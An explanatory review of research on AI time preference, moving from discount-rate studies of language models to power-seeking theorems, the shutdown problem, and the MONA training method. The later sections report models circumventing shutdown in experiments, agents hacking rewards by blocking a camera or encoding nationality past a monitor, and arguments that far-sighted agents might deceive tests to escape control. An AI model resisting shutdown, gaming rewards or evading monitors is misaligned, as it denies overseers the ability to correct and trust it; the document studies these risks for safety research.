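Rios-Sialer and colleagues also searched for each model's indifference points. For each of the 27 questions, they varied the later amount, up to 20 times the immediate one, and looked for the point where the answer changed. The table compares the two methods for answers without written reasoning.

| Model | k from the questionnaire | Median k from switching points | Questions with a switching point |
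|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.018 | 26 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B, as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 0.033 | 24 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 0.057 | 8 of 27 |
| Qwen3-8B, as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 0.002 | 9 of 27 |

Both models are more patient than people according to the questionnaire, but less patient according to the switching points, except when Qwen3-8B is playing the heroin user. The discount rate estimated from the switching points is seven times as high as the questionnaire estimate for Qwen3-4B, and 36 times as high for Qwen3-8B. The medians for Qwen3-8B are a poor summary of its behaviour because they rest on only eight or nine questions. But if the model had a stable discount rate, both methods should have given similar estimates.

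Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, used the third method and often found no sensible curve to fit. They offered open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families a range of sums up to $85, with delays of up to 180 days. They then modelled the chance of waiting as a function of the delay d and the premium r, which is the extra money as a fraction of the sooner amount:

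P(wait) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r))).

For a hyperbolic agent that can have the smaller sum today, the premium that makes waiting just worthwhile is kd, where k is the discount rate and d is the delay. The line of indifference should therefore slope upwards, because longer delays require larger premiums. For Qwen3-4B with written reasoning, it sloped downwards, as if the model required a smaller premium for a longer wait. Most of the other models also lacked the expected pattern. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, though it discounted only weakly over short delays.

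In the same study, written reasoning made models more consistent in other ways, such as keeping a stable ranking of options and choosing gambles with the highest average payoff. Their trouble with delays therefore isn't just a general inability to make coherent choices.

### What prompts, language and written reasoning change

The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than anything else in the question. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the larger sum every time when it came second, but only 23% of the time when it came first. Averaging the two orders gives 62%, which wrongly suggests a mild preference for waiting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was just as sensitive to order. Claude Opus 4.7 had a much more stable preference for waiting, choosing the larger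 sum 96% of the time in one order and 92% in the other.

Written reasoning has no consistent effect. It made GPT-4 more patient, though still less patient than people. It made Qwen3-4B less patient. After explaining its reasoning, the model almost always took the immediate money, even when the later amount was much larger, and the researchers found switching points for only 10 questions instead of 26. It turned down $85 in a week for $31 today, citing possible inflation, and still took the $31 when the later amount was $620. The last choice implies a k above 2.7 per day, more than a thousand times the questionnaire's estimate for the same model. In Qwen3-8B, written reasoning raised the number of questions with a switching point from 8 to 12.

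Sometimes the answer didn't follow from the reasoning, as often happened in the four-in-a-row games. Qwen3-4B once wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then chose to wait. In another question, it gave nearly the same argument for immediate money at $924 and at $925, but took the money now at $924 and waited at $925.

The heroin-user role had equally mixed effects. On the questionnaire, it multiplied k by about 1.6, close to the roughly twofold difference between heroin patients and other people. But with written reasoning, Qwen3-8B in this role chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, because it described a patient practising self-control during recovery. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately.

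Goli and Singh tested both GPT models in 22 languages. The models were more patient in languages that can describe the future without a special tense, such as German and Mandarin. Earlier research found that speakers of such languages also save and plan more. The models may have learned this pattern from what people write in each language. Differences in translation could also contribute, since GPT translated the prompts.

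No study varied all these factors together, so the share of the disagreement that each one explains is unknown. But comparisons within a single model show that a published discount rate depends on the prompt and method as well as the model.

### Holding out for a better job

A job-search task can measure patience across a sequence of decisions. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models the role of an unemployed worker. Each day the worker receives a benefit and one job offer. Accepting means earning that wage every day from then on. The prompt includes the average offer, how much offers vary, the daily chance of dying, and an instruction to maximise lifetime income.

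The lowest wage that the model accepts reveals its discount factor. If w is that wage and b is the benefit, then

w − b = (γ/(1−γ)) × (the average amount by which a new offer exceeds w, counting lower offers as zero).

The left side is what the worker gives up by turning down w for one day, and the right side is the discounted gain from a better offer. Suppose the benefit is 50 and offers are equally likely to be 100 or 200. Turning down 100 costs 50 today, and the next offer is better by 50 on average, so the worker is indifferent at γ = 0.5. A more patient worker holds out for 200. (Any chance of dying lowers the effective γ.)

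Cook and colleagues found average discount factors between about 0.2 and 0.8 per period. A period in the job-search prompt is a day, so even at 0.8, income a month away has only about 0.1% of the weight of income today. The only reason to discount in this task is the chance of dying, so these choices are myopic under the stated objective unless that chance is high.

Models may appear to discount later income heavily because they can't work out the value of waiting and use a rule of thumb instead, rather than because they are impatient. Suppose offers average 200 with a standard deviation of 50, and a model accepts any offer above the average. Its choices would match a γ of 0.83 if the benefit is 100, and 0.71 if it is 150. A worker with a γ of 0.99 and a benefit of 100 would hold out for about 271.

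Other results in the paper fit this explanation. The lowest acceptable wage rose with the average offer in every model, and with the benefit in most of them. The wage should have fallen as the stated chance of dying rose, because a worker who may die soon has less to gain from holding out. But that chance had no significant effect in seven of the eight models, and in the eighth the wage rose with it. These models didn't clearly take the chance of dying into account, though the prompts may have varied it too little to show an effect.

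The estimates also shifted with the wording. Cook and colleagues reworded the same problem as the sale of a financial asset, in case models were recalling the textbook version about jobs. The estimated γ was 0.46 higher with the job version than with the asset version in Mistral Small 3.1, and 0.52 lower in OLMo 2. Even with the model and prompt fixed, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted almost any offer, so no discount factor described its choices.

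### One marshmallow now or two later

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, an experiment on self-control in children. At each of 20 steps, an agent could eat one marshmallow and end the trial, or wait. If it waited through all the steps, it got two. The researchers ran 84,540 trials with eight models, varying whether agents could see each other's choices, whether they had to question themselves before acting, and what role they played.

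On average across the conditions, 17.6% of agents ate the marshmallow early, including 6.2% at the first step. If the larger reward is 20 steps away, an agent that discounts exponentially by a factor of γ per step should wait when 2γ²⁰ > 1, or when γ is above 0.966. Waiting becomes more attractive as the larger reward gets closer, so an agent with a fixed discount curve should eat at the first step or never.

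Nearly two thirds of the early claims came after the first step, so a fixed curve can't explain them. Random variation could explain them, because the models sampled their answers, and so could the growing record of time spent waiting. In their explanations, agents that gave up early mostly wrote about craving, while those that gave up late more often weighed costs and benefits or complained of fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models were most likely reproducing the way people write about self-control, since nothing in the task could tire them.

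Roles had the largest effect. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times higher for agents playing a child, and 5.6 times higher for those playing an older person, than for those playing an adult. Agents told that they craved marshmallows had about four times the odds of those not told this. Seeing other agents' choices made almost no difference, and requiring agents to question themselves raised the odds by 10%.

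*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* describes a similar experiment with 19,200 trials, in which 24.1% of agents ate early. When the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings, almost every agent waited until the end, so most of the impatience came from the roles in the prompt. The high completion rate without roles doesn't prove that the models are patient, because the marshmallow test is famous and a model may have learned that waiting is the answer people admire. Waiting also required no effort and took no time away from other tasks.

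### Deadlines that rule out the larger reward

A preference for waiting is a mistake if the reward will arrive too late to be useful. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested this by adding a deadline to their investment question, which offers $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a coherent model should choose it however patient it is. The table shows how often four of the 30 models chose the ten-year option instead.

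| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| None | 99% | 96% | 94% | 88% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose an option that couldn't arrive in time about half the time. At these deadlines it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first, rather than guessing, and at two years it changed its answer every time the researchers swapped the order. The original Qwen3-4B chose the late option more than half the time at all three deadlines. Several leading commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and models in the Claude family, were 95–100% coherent. Most of the open-weight models with about 4 billion parameters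 or fewer were less than 50% coherent.

The small models failed because they didn't apply the deadline, which is part of the objective, to the payment dates. Discounting doesn't explain these failures, since an agent that cared less about later money would choose the $20,000 more often, and that is the right answer here.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that even the Claude models succeed through a simple cutoff, choosing the sooner option for any deadline under ten years. The table can't establish this, because a model that compared the payment date with the deadline would give the same answers. Their other evidence is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to order at deadlines of 20 and 50 years. But both options arrive in time at those deadlines, so the models had no late payment to rule out. A better test would move the larger payment to year three. A model that compares dates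 would then switch at three years, while one with a fixed cutoff would still switch at ten.

### Locating and steering time preference

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 failed the deadline test even though its activations contain information about the deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues recorded activations for 4,588 prompts with time limits from seconds to centuries. At the end of the user's message, the activations were ordered from the shortest limit to the longest but not yet separated by the option the model would choose. Three tokens later, just before the reply, they were clearly separated by choice. This change happens mostly in the attention layers.

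Linear probes, activation patching and a faster method that estimates each component's influence from gradients all pointed to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network, as the location of this process. A probe at layer 26 distinguished short-term from long-term orientation with 99.2% accuracy. The attention component in layer 24 stood out in every method except probing.

That region is large and isn't specific to time. In the same layers, a probe could also read how reliable a chain of mathematical reasoning was, with about 95% accuracy. The researchers repeated the patching in nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the attention effect peaked at a similar relative depth in each. But in models with 4 billion parameters or more, patching the attention output of the best layer restored only 18–30% of the effect, compared with about 90% in the smallest. The process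 seems more spread out in larger models, which could make it harder to control from one place.

The researchers then steered the model with a vector from one of their probes. At layer 22, the strongest steering that worked well multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 77%. Slightly stronger steering made the model's writing worse. Steering in the opposite direction made short-term answers more likely. The same vector had less effect at layer 26, where the probe had been most accurate.

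In longer answers, the vector moved the model from dealing with immediate problems to discussing strategy. It may therefore have changed what the model wrote about rather than the weight it gives to later rewards. A stricter test would check whether steering lowers k on new questions and whether the steered model still respects deadlines. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call their steering evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model.

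Patience may also be hard to change without changing attitudes to risk. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a direction in several models' activations that ranges from avoiding risk to seeking it. Pushing a model towards seeking risk lowered its discount rate, making it more patient, and pushing it the other way raised the rate. In people, by contrast, risk aversion tends to go with patience.

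The models' pattern would make sense if they treated a delayed payment as one that might never arrive, since an agent that avoids risk would then prefer money now. Cook and colleagues also tried separate vectors for risk and patience in the job-search task and found no clear difference between them. The risk vector could shift the discount factor of Phi 4, a small model, across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3. A developer who tried to make an agent more patient this way could therefore also make it more willing to gamble, or could fail to change it at all.

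### From money questions to an agent's own tasks

Answers about money don't even reliably predict other answers about money. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers implied a k of 0.0025, which makes $20,000 in six months worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years worth about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000. But when Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered it that choice with no deadline, it chose the $100,000 97% of the time. These sums are larger than the questionnaire's, which may explain the mismatch, so a k estimated from one range of amounts can't be applied to another.

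Questions about money differ greatly from an agent's work. The money is imaginary, and a model asked to act as a survey participant may answer as it expects a person would. A coding agent works towards passing tests or finishing a request, and its delays are measured in turns rather than days. The agents that learned to stop early on AppWorld under a discount of 5% per turn might still choose to wait a week for $85. A model that always takes cash today might spend hours on a careful repair because training rewarded it for finishing.

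None of these studies compared a model's discount rate for money, k, with how it weighs delayed results in tool-using work. So far, k is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent will invest effort early for a later benefit or cut corners. A model's answers about money are more likely to be relevant when the agent's task is a choice about money, such as advising someone on savings. Even then, order and wording affect the answers enough that a developer should test the exact prompt the agent will use.

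Researchers could run a fairly simple experiment to compare models' answers to questionnaires about money with their behaviour as agents. They could ask a coding agent to choose between a quick patch that earns a small score immediately and a thorough repair that earns a larger score after a stated number of turns. They could tell the agent exactly what each option would earn, and vary the delay and the order of the options. If the models that were most patient about money also chose the repair most often, the questionnaires would be of some use for predicting an agent's behaviour.

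## What longer horizons do to an agent's conduct

A coding agent that chooses a thorough repair over a quick patch gives up some reward now to get more later. The longer an agent's horizon, the more such trade-offs are worthwhile, including some its designers may not want.

### Paying now for tools and choices

Suppose a robot earns 1 at every step by collecting parts. It can also stop for ten steps to build a better tool, and then earn 1.5 at every step forever. With a discount factor of γ, carrying on is worth 1/(1−γ), and building the tool is worth 1.5γ¹⁰/(1−γ). The tool is worth building when γ¹⁰ is more than 2/3, which means γ is above about 0.96. At γ = 0.9, carrying on is worth 10 and building the tool is worth 5.2. At γ = 0.99, carrying on is worth 100 and building the tool is worth 136.

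The same reasoning applies to keeping a choice open. In 20 steps, the robot will move permanently into a workshop that pays a fixed reward per step. It doesn't yet know the amount, but any value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With one workshop available, it expects 1/2 per step. If it can compare two and take the better one, it expects 2/3. Having the second workshop available is therefore worth

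γ²⁰/(6(1−γ))

today. That is 0.2 at γ = 0.9, 13.6 at 0.99 and 52 at 0.997, and a rational robot would pay up to that amount to keep the second workshop open.

Resources and options help with many different goals, so some researchers expect patient agents to seek them whatever their goals are, even if the agents don't value them for their own sake. Continuing to run is useful for similar reasons.

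### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this expectation into theorems about MDPs. They define a state's power as the best return the agent could get from that state, averaged over many possible reward functions and rescaled to a reward per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a dead end has power 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, as with the two workshops.

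Their theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions, which they define by taking any reward function and considering every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose an agent at a junction can go left and shut down for good, or go right through a corridor to three rooms and stay in whichever it likes. All the rewards differ, including the reward for being shut down, which may be high or low.

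When γ = 0, the agent compares only the next rewards for being shut down and for being in the corridor, so going right is best in half of the reassignments. When γ is close enough to 1, the corridor hardly matters, and the agent compares being shut down with the best of the three rooms. Going right is then best in three quarters of the reassignments, or in 99.9% if there are 1,000 rooms.

One of the theorems holds at every γ. If the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, the action with more options is optimal for at least as many reassignments. This condition is hard to meet. The corridor alone breaks it, because nothing on the left corresponds to passing through it. A second theorem needs much less symmetry but applies only at γ = 1, where the agent maximises average reward, so temporary stretches don't count. Turner and colleagues conclude from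 this theorem that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, because staying alive leaves thousands of other outcomes open.

Blackwell's result implies that if one room is strictly best on average, going there is also optimal for every discount factor γ above the problem's Blackwell threshold, which is below 1 but may be extremely close to it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ near 1 would gather resources at the expense of others.

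### Are trained agents like optimal ones?

The theorems describe optimal policies in finite MDPs, and trained agents are rarely optimal for any reward. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covers a wider range of decision procedures that can be redirected to different outcomes by changing their parameters. Its prediction about trained agents still holds only to the extent that they optimise their training reward.

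Counting reassignments is also a questionable way to estimate likelihood, because designers don't choose rewards at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that knowing what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values tells us little about how that agent will behave.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar addressed trained agents more directly in 2023. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in the training situations. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping two rewards gives one that favours carrying on, provided the discount factor γ is high enough. If there are many ways to carry on, most of the reward functions the agent might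 have learned favour doing so.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats learned goals as more orderly than a random draw. It studies agents trained to seek objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, and proposes that a few hidden variables, which change predictably during training, explain the agents' goals. The theorems therefore give a reason why avoiding shutdown could serve many goals at a high γ, but they do not establish how likely a trained agent is to avoid it.

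### Patience and the off switch

An agent that expects someone to switch it off can leave the switch alone or spend effort on interfering with it. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that more patient agents will accept larger costs to interfere. His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts, with each list below giving the number it discovers at each step:

1. The agent is patient enough to prefer (0, 101) to (50, 0), whatever happens afterwards.
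2. It is indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown), because a step without discoveries is no better than being off.
3. It therefore prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown).

The agent would give up 50 facts at the first step to delay a shutdown that would otherwise come at the second step. An agent that discounts exponentially would give up as many as 101γ facts, which is about 50 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

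The general theorem requires four conditions besides patience. The agent's preference between two outcomes can't depend on what other options are available. The agent can care only about its success at each step and when shutdown happens. It must prefer one of any two outcomes or be exactly indifferent between them (completeness), and its preferences must be transitive. Under these conditions, whenever the agent would trade some success now for more later, it would also make a sacrifice to prevent shutdown or to cause it, depending on which it prefers. A completely impatient agent would avoid the problem, but Thornley expects it to be nearly useless, since a step is only the time between two actions.

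Thornley prefers to give up completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences could prefer more facts to fewer when comparing runs of the same length, but have no preference between a short run and a long one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, using a model in which a person gives an assistant shutdown instructions.

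Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 with agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay shutdown. As Thorstad describes, their training rewards an agent for choosing each possible run length equally often and for collecting as many coins as it can in that time. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. But if a short run allows one coin and a long run allows ten, the trained agent collects 5.5 on average, while an ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects ten. The trained agent gets a full score for usefulness only because the measure compares it with the best result for each run length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

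Thorstad also argues that Thornley's setting leaves out the request to shut down. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, so an agent that cares about harm might prefer to stop. An agent could also care about obeying the request itself. Thornley's answer to proposals of this second kind is that training might teach an agent not to block the button without teaching it to avoid interference in general. The agent might then use methods that nobody trained against, such as misleading arguments, and a patient agent would give up a lot to find them.

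Resistance to shutdown doesn't require a long horizon. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88–95% of the time. Telling them to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In a separate test, a Google DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models may just have been trying to finish a short task, so these results are weak evidence about their patience.

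### The case for restricting long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that governments should restrict agents that plan over long periods. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if this helps it reach its goal. Cohen and colleagues think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents, because a far-sighted agent may behave well in a test to get released, and giving it a real opportunity to escape would make the test unsafe. They propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

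If testing can't reveal the danger, a rule based on how developers build an agent makes more sense than one based on its test results. But the proposal depends on inferring what trained agents do from what is optimal for a goal, and that inference is disputed. It also gives up the benefits of agents that plan well, which could be large.

It is also hard to decide which agents the rule covers. Regulators can't infer an agent's horizon from its discount factor, since most language-model training uses γ = 1 within episodes that may be very short. Success on long tasks isn't a reliable measure either, because an agent can achieve it by correcting mistakes as they arise. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. These sequences are easier to observe than a planning horizon, but even a short one can have consequences years later.

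### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also try to limit an agent's foresight during training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, designed a method to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce an early action that sets up a later hack. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits each action only with

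immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how much the action improves future prospects. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0 and letting the overseer supply the foresight. The agent can still learn the early steps of a long plan, but only if they look useful to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests. This raised its reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code.

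In the second environment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Changing only the stated nationality greatly reduced its accuracy. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

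The third environment was a small grid where the agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect two rewards. The MONA agent pushed in one box, while agents optimised over longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

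MONA limits performance because the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected test outputs.

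The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model completed the decision, and the approval was the score that decision received. The trained model again learned to hide the nationality, this time for the copy to use.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with a less reliable overseer. In the original study's data from a neural-network version of the camera task, the ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two small models that predicted intended behaviour and hacking. His best agent of this kind never hacked either, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have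 been too poorly trained to find the hack, and the result doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

### When short training gives long-term behaviour

Setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

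| Previous action | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so it is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. With γ at 0, a standard policy-gradient method learned to defect, as the researchers intended.

The next experiment added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that cooperated made their own later steps more rewarding, so they scored well and the method copied them. Cooperation often spread, even though each agent's own learning rule still had γ = 0.

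Q-learning with γ = 0 also failed in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its last action, so most of its cooperation came just after cooperating, when the reward was 0, and most of its defection came just after defecting, when the reward was −0.5. Cooperating could therefore look as good as defecting, although defecting always gives a higher reward at the current step.

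As a remedy, the researchers moved agents between copies of the environment, so that an agent's investment benefited whichever agent came next. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most set-ups. The remedy worked poorly in a simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training had made predictions more accurate but also changed users' interests faster and further.

Some developers deliberately connect one task to the next. The prompt for a navigation task in *Connect the Dots* (2026) tells a language-model agent that information it gathers on the way to the goal may help with similar tasks later.

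Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever unit the developer chooses, such as one conversation. The incentivized episode is the period over which training penalises an agent for ignoring the consequences of its actions. In Krueger's experiment, the developer might call each step an episode, but population-based training rewarded agents for effects that lasted beyond that step.

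Even when the two episodes match, the agent's goals may extend beyond the episode. Suppose training rewards an agent for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes. An agent that wants as many coins as possible in those ten minutes could earn the same reward as one that wants as many as possible over all time. Training would then not directly favour the first goal, and it might favour the second if that goal were simpler to represent. Carlsmith compares this with evolution, which never selected people for effects a trillion years away, although some people care about them.

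Short-term feedback can also encourage a long-term goal directly. If an overseer rewards actions that seem likely to raise a company's profits over many years, the agent may learn to pursue those profits. MONA, a training method from Farquhar and colleagues, uses this kind of feedback in its approval step. They acknowledge that the method removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't attempt them.

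An agent that cares only about the current episode has little reason to hide a bad goal from a test if hiding it would reduce its reward in that episode. An agent with longer-term goals might accept the lower reward to avoid retraining. Researchers could test for longer-term goals directly by training agents on ten-minute episodes and then letting them give up a coin now for several that appear after the episode ends. They would have to prevent the later coins from affecting training, so that any preference for them came from the learned goal.

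### What short-sighted agents neglect

An agent that ignores the future has no incentive to manipulate or protect it. In Krueger's game, always defecting is the intended behaviour at γ = 0, but it earns −0.5 per step, or about −500 over 1,000 steps, while always cooperating earns 0.

Suppose a shortcut saves a coding agent 5 units of work today but adds 0.1 units of maintenance at every later step. An agent with a discount factor γ below about 0.98 takes the shortcut, because it values all the later maintenance at less than 5 units. For the same reason, an agent may skip safety checks that take time now but prevent accidents later. A short horizon can also keep an agent from doing the preparation a long task requires, and discounting by 5% per turn lowered success rates on AppWorld.

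Keeping options open can make an agent more careful. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase immediately, because nobody can undo the damage and an intact vase leaves more options. The reasoning that favours avoiding shutdown can therefore also favour avoiding irreversible harm.

Training with MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) can teach an agent to take later problems into account without a long training horizon, but only if the overseer notices those problems. If the overseer approves a coding agent's shortcut because the tests pass, the agent learns to take shortcuts that leave maintenance work to someone else.
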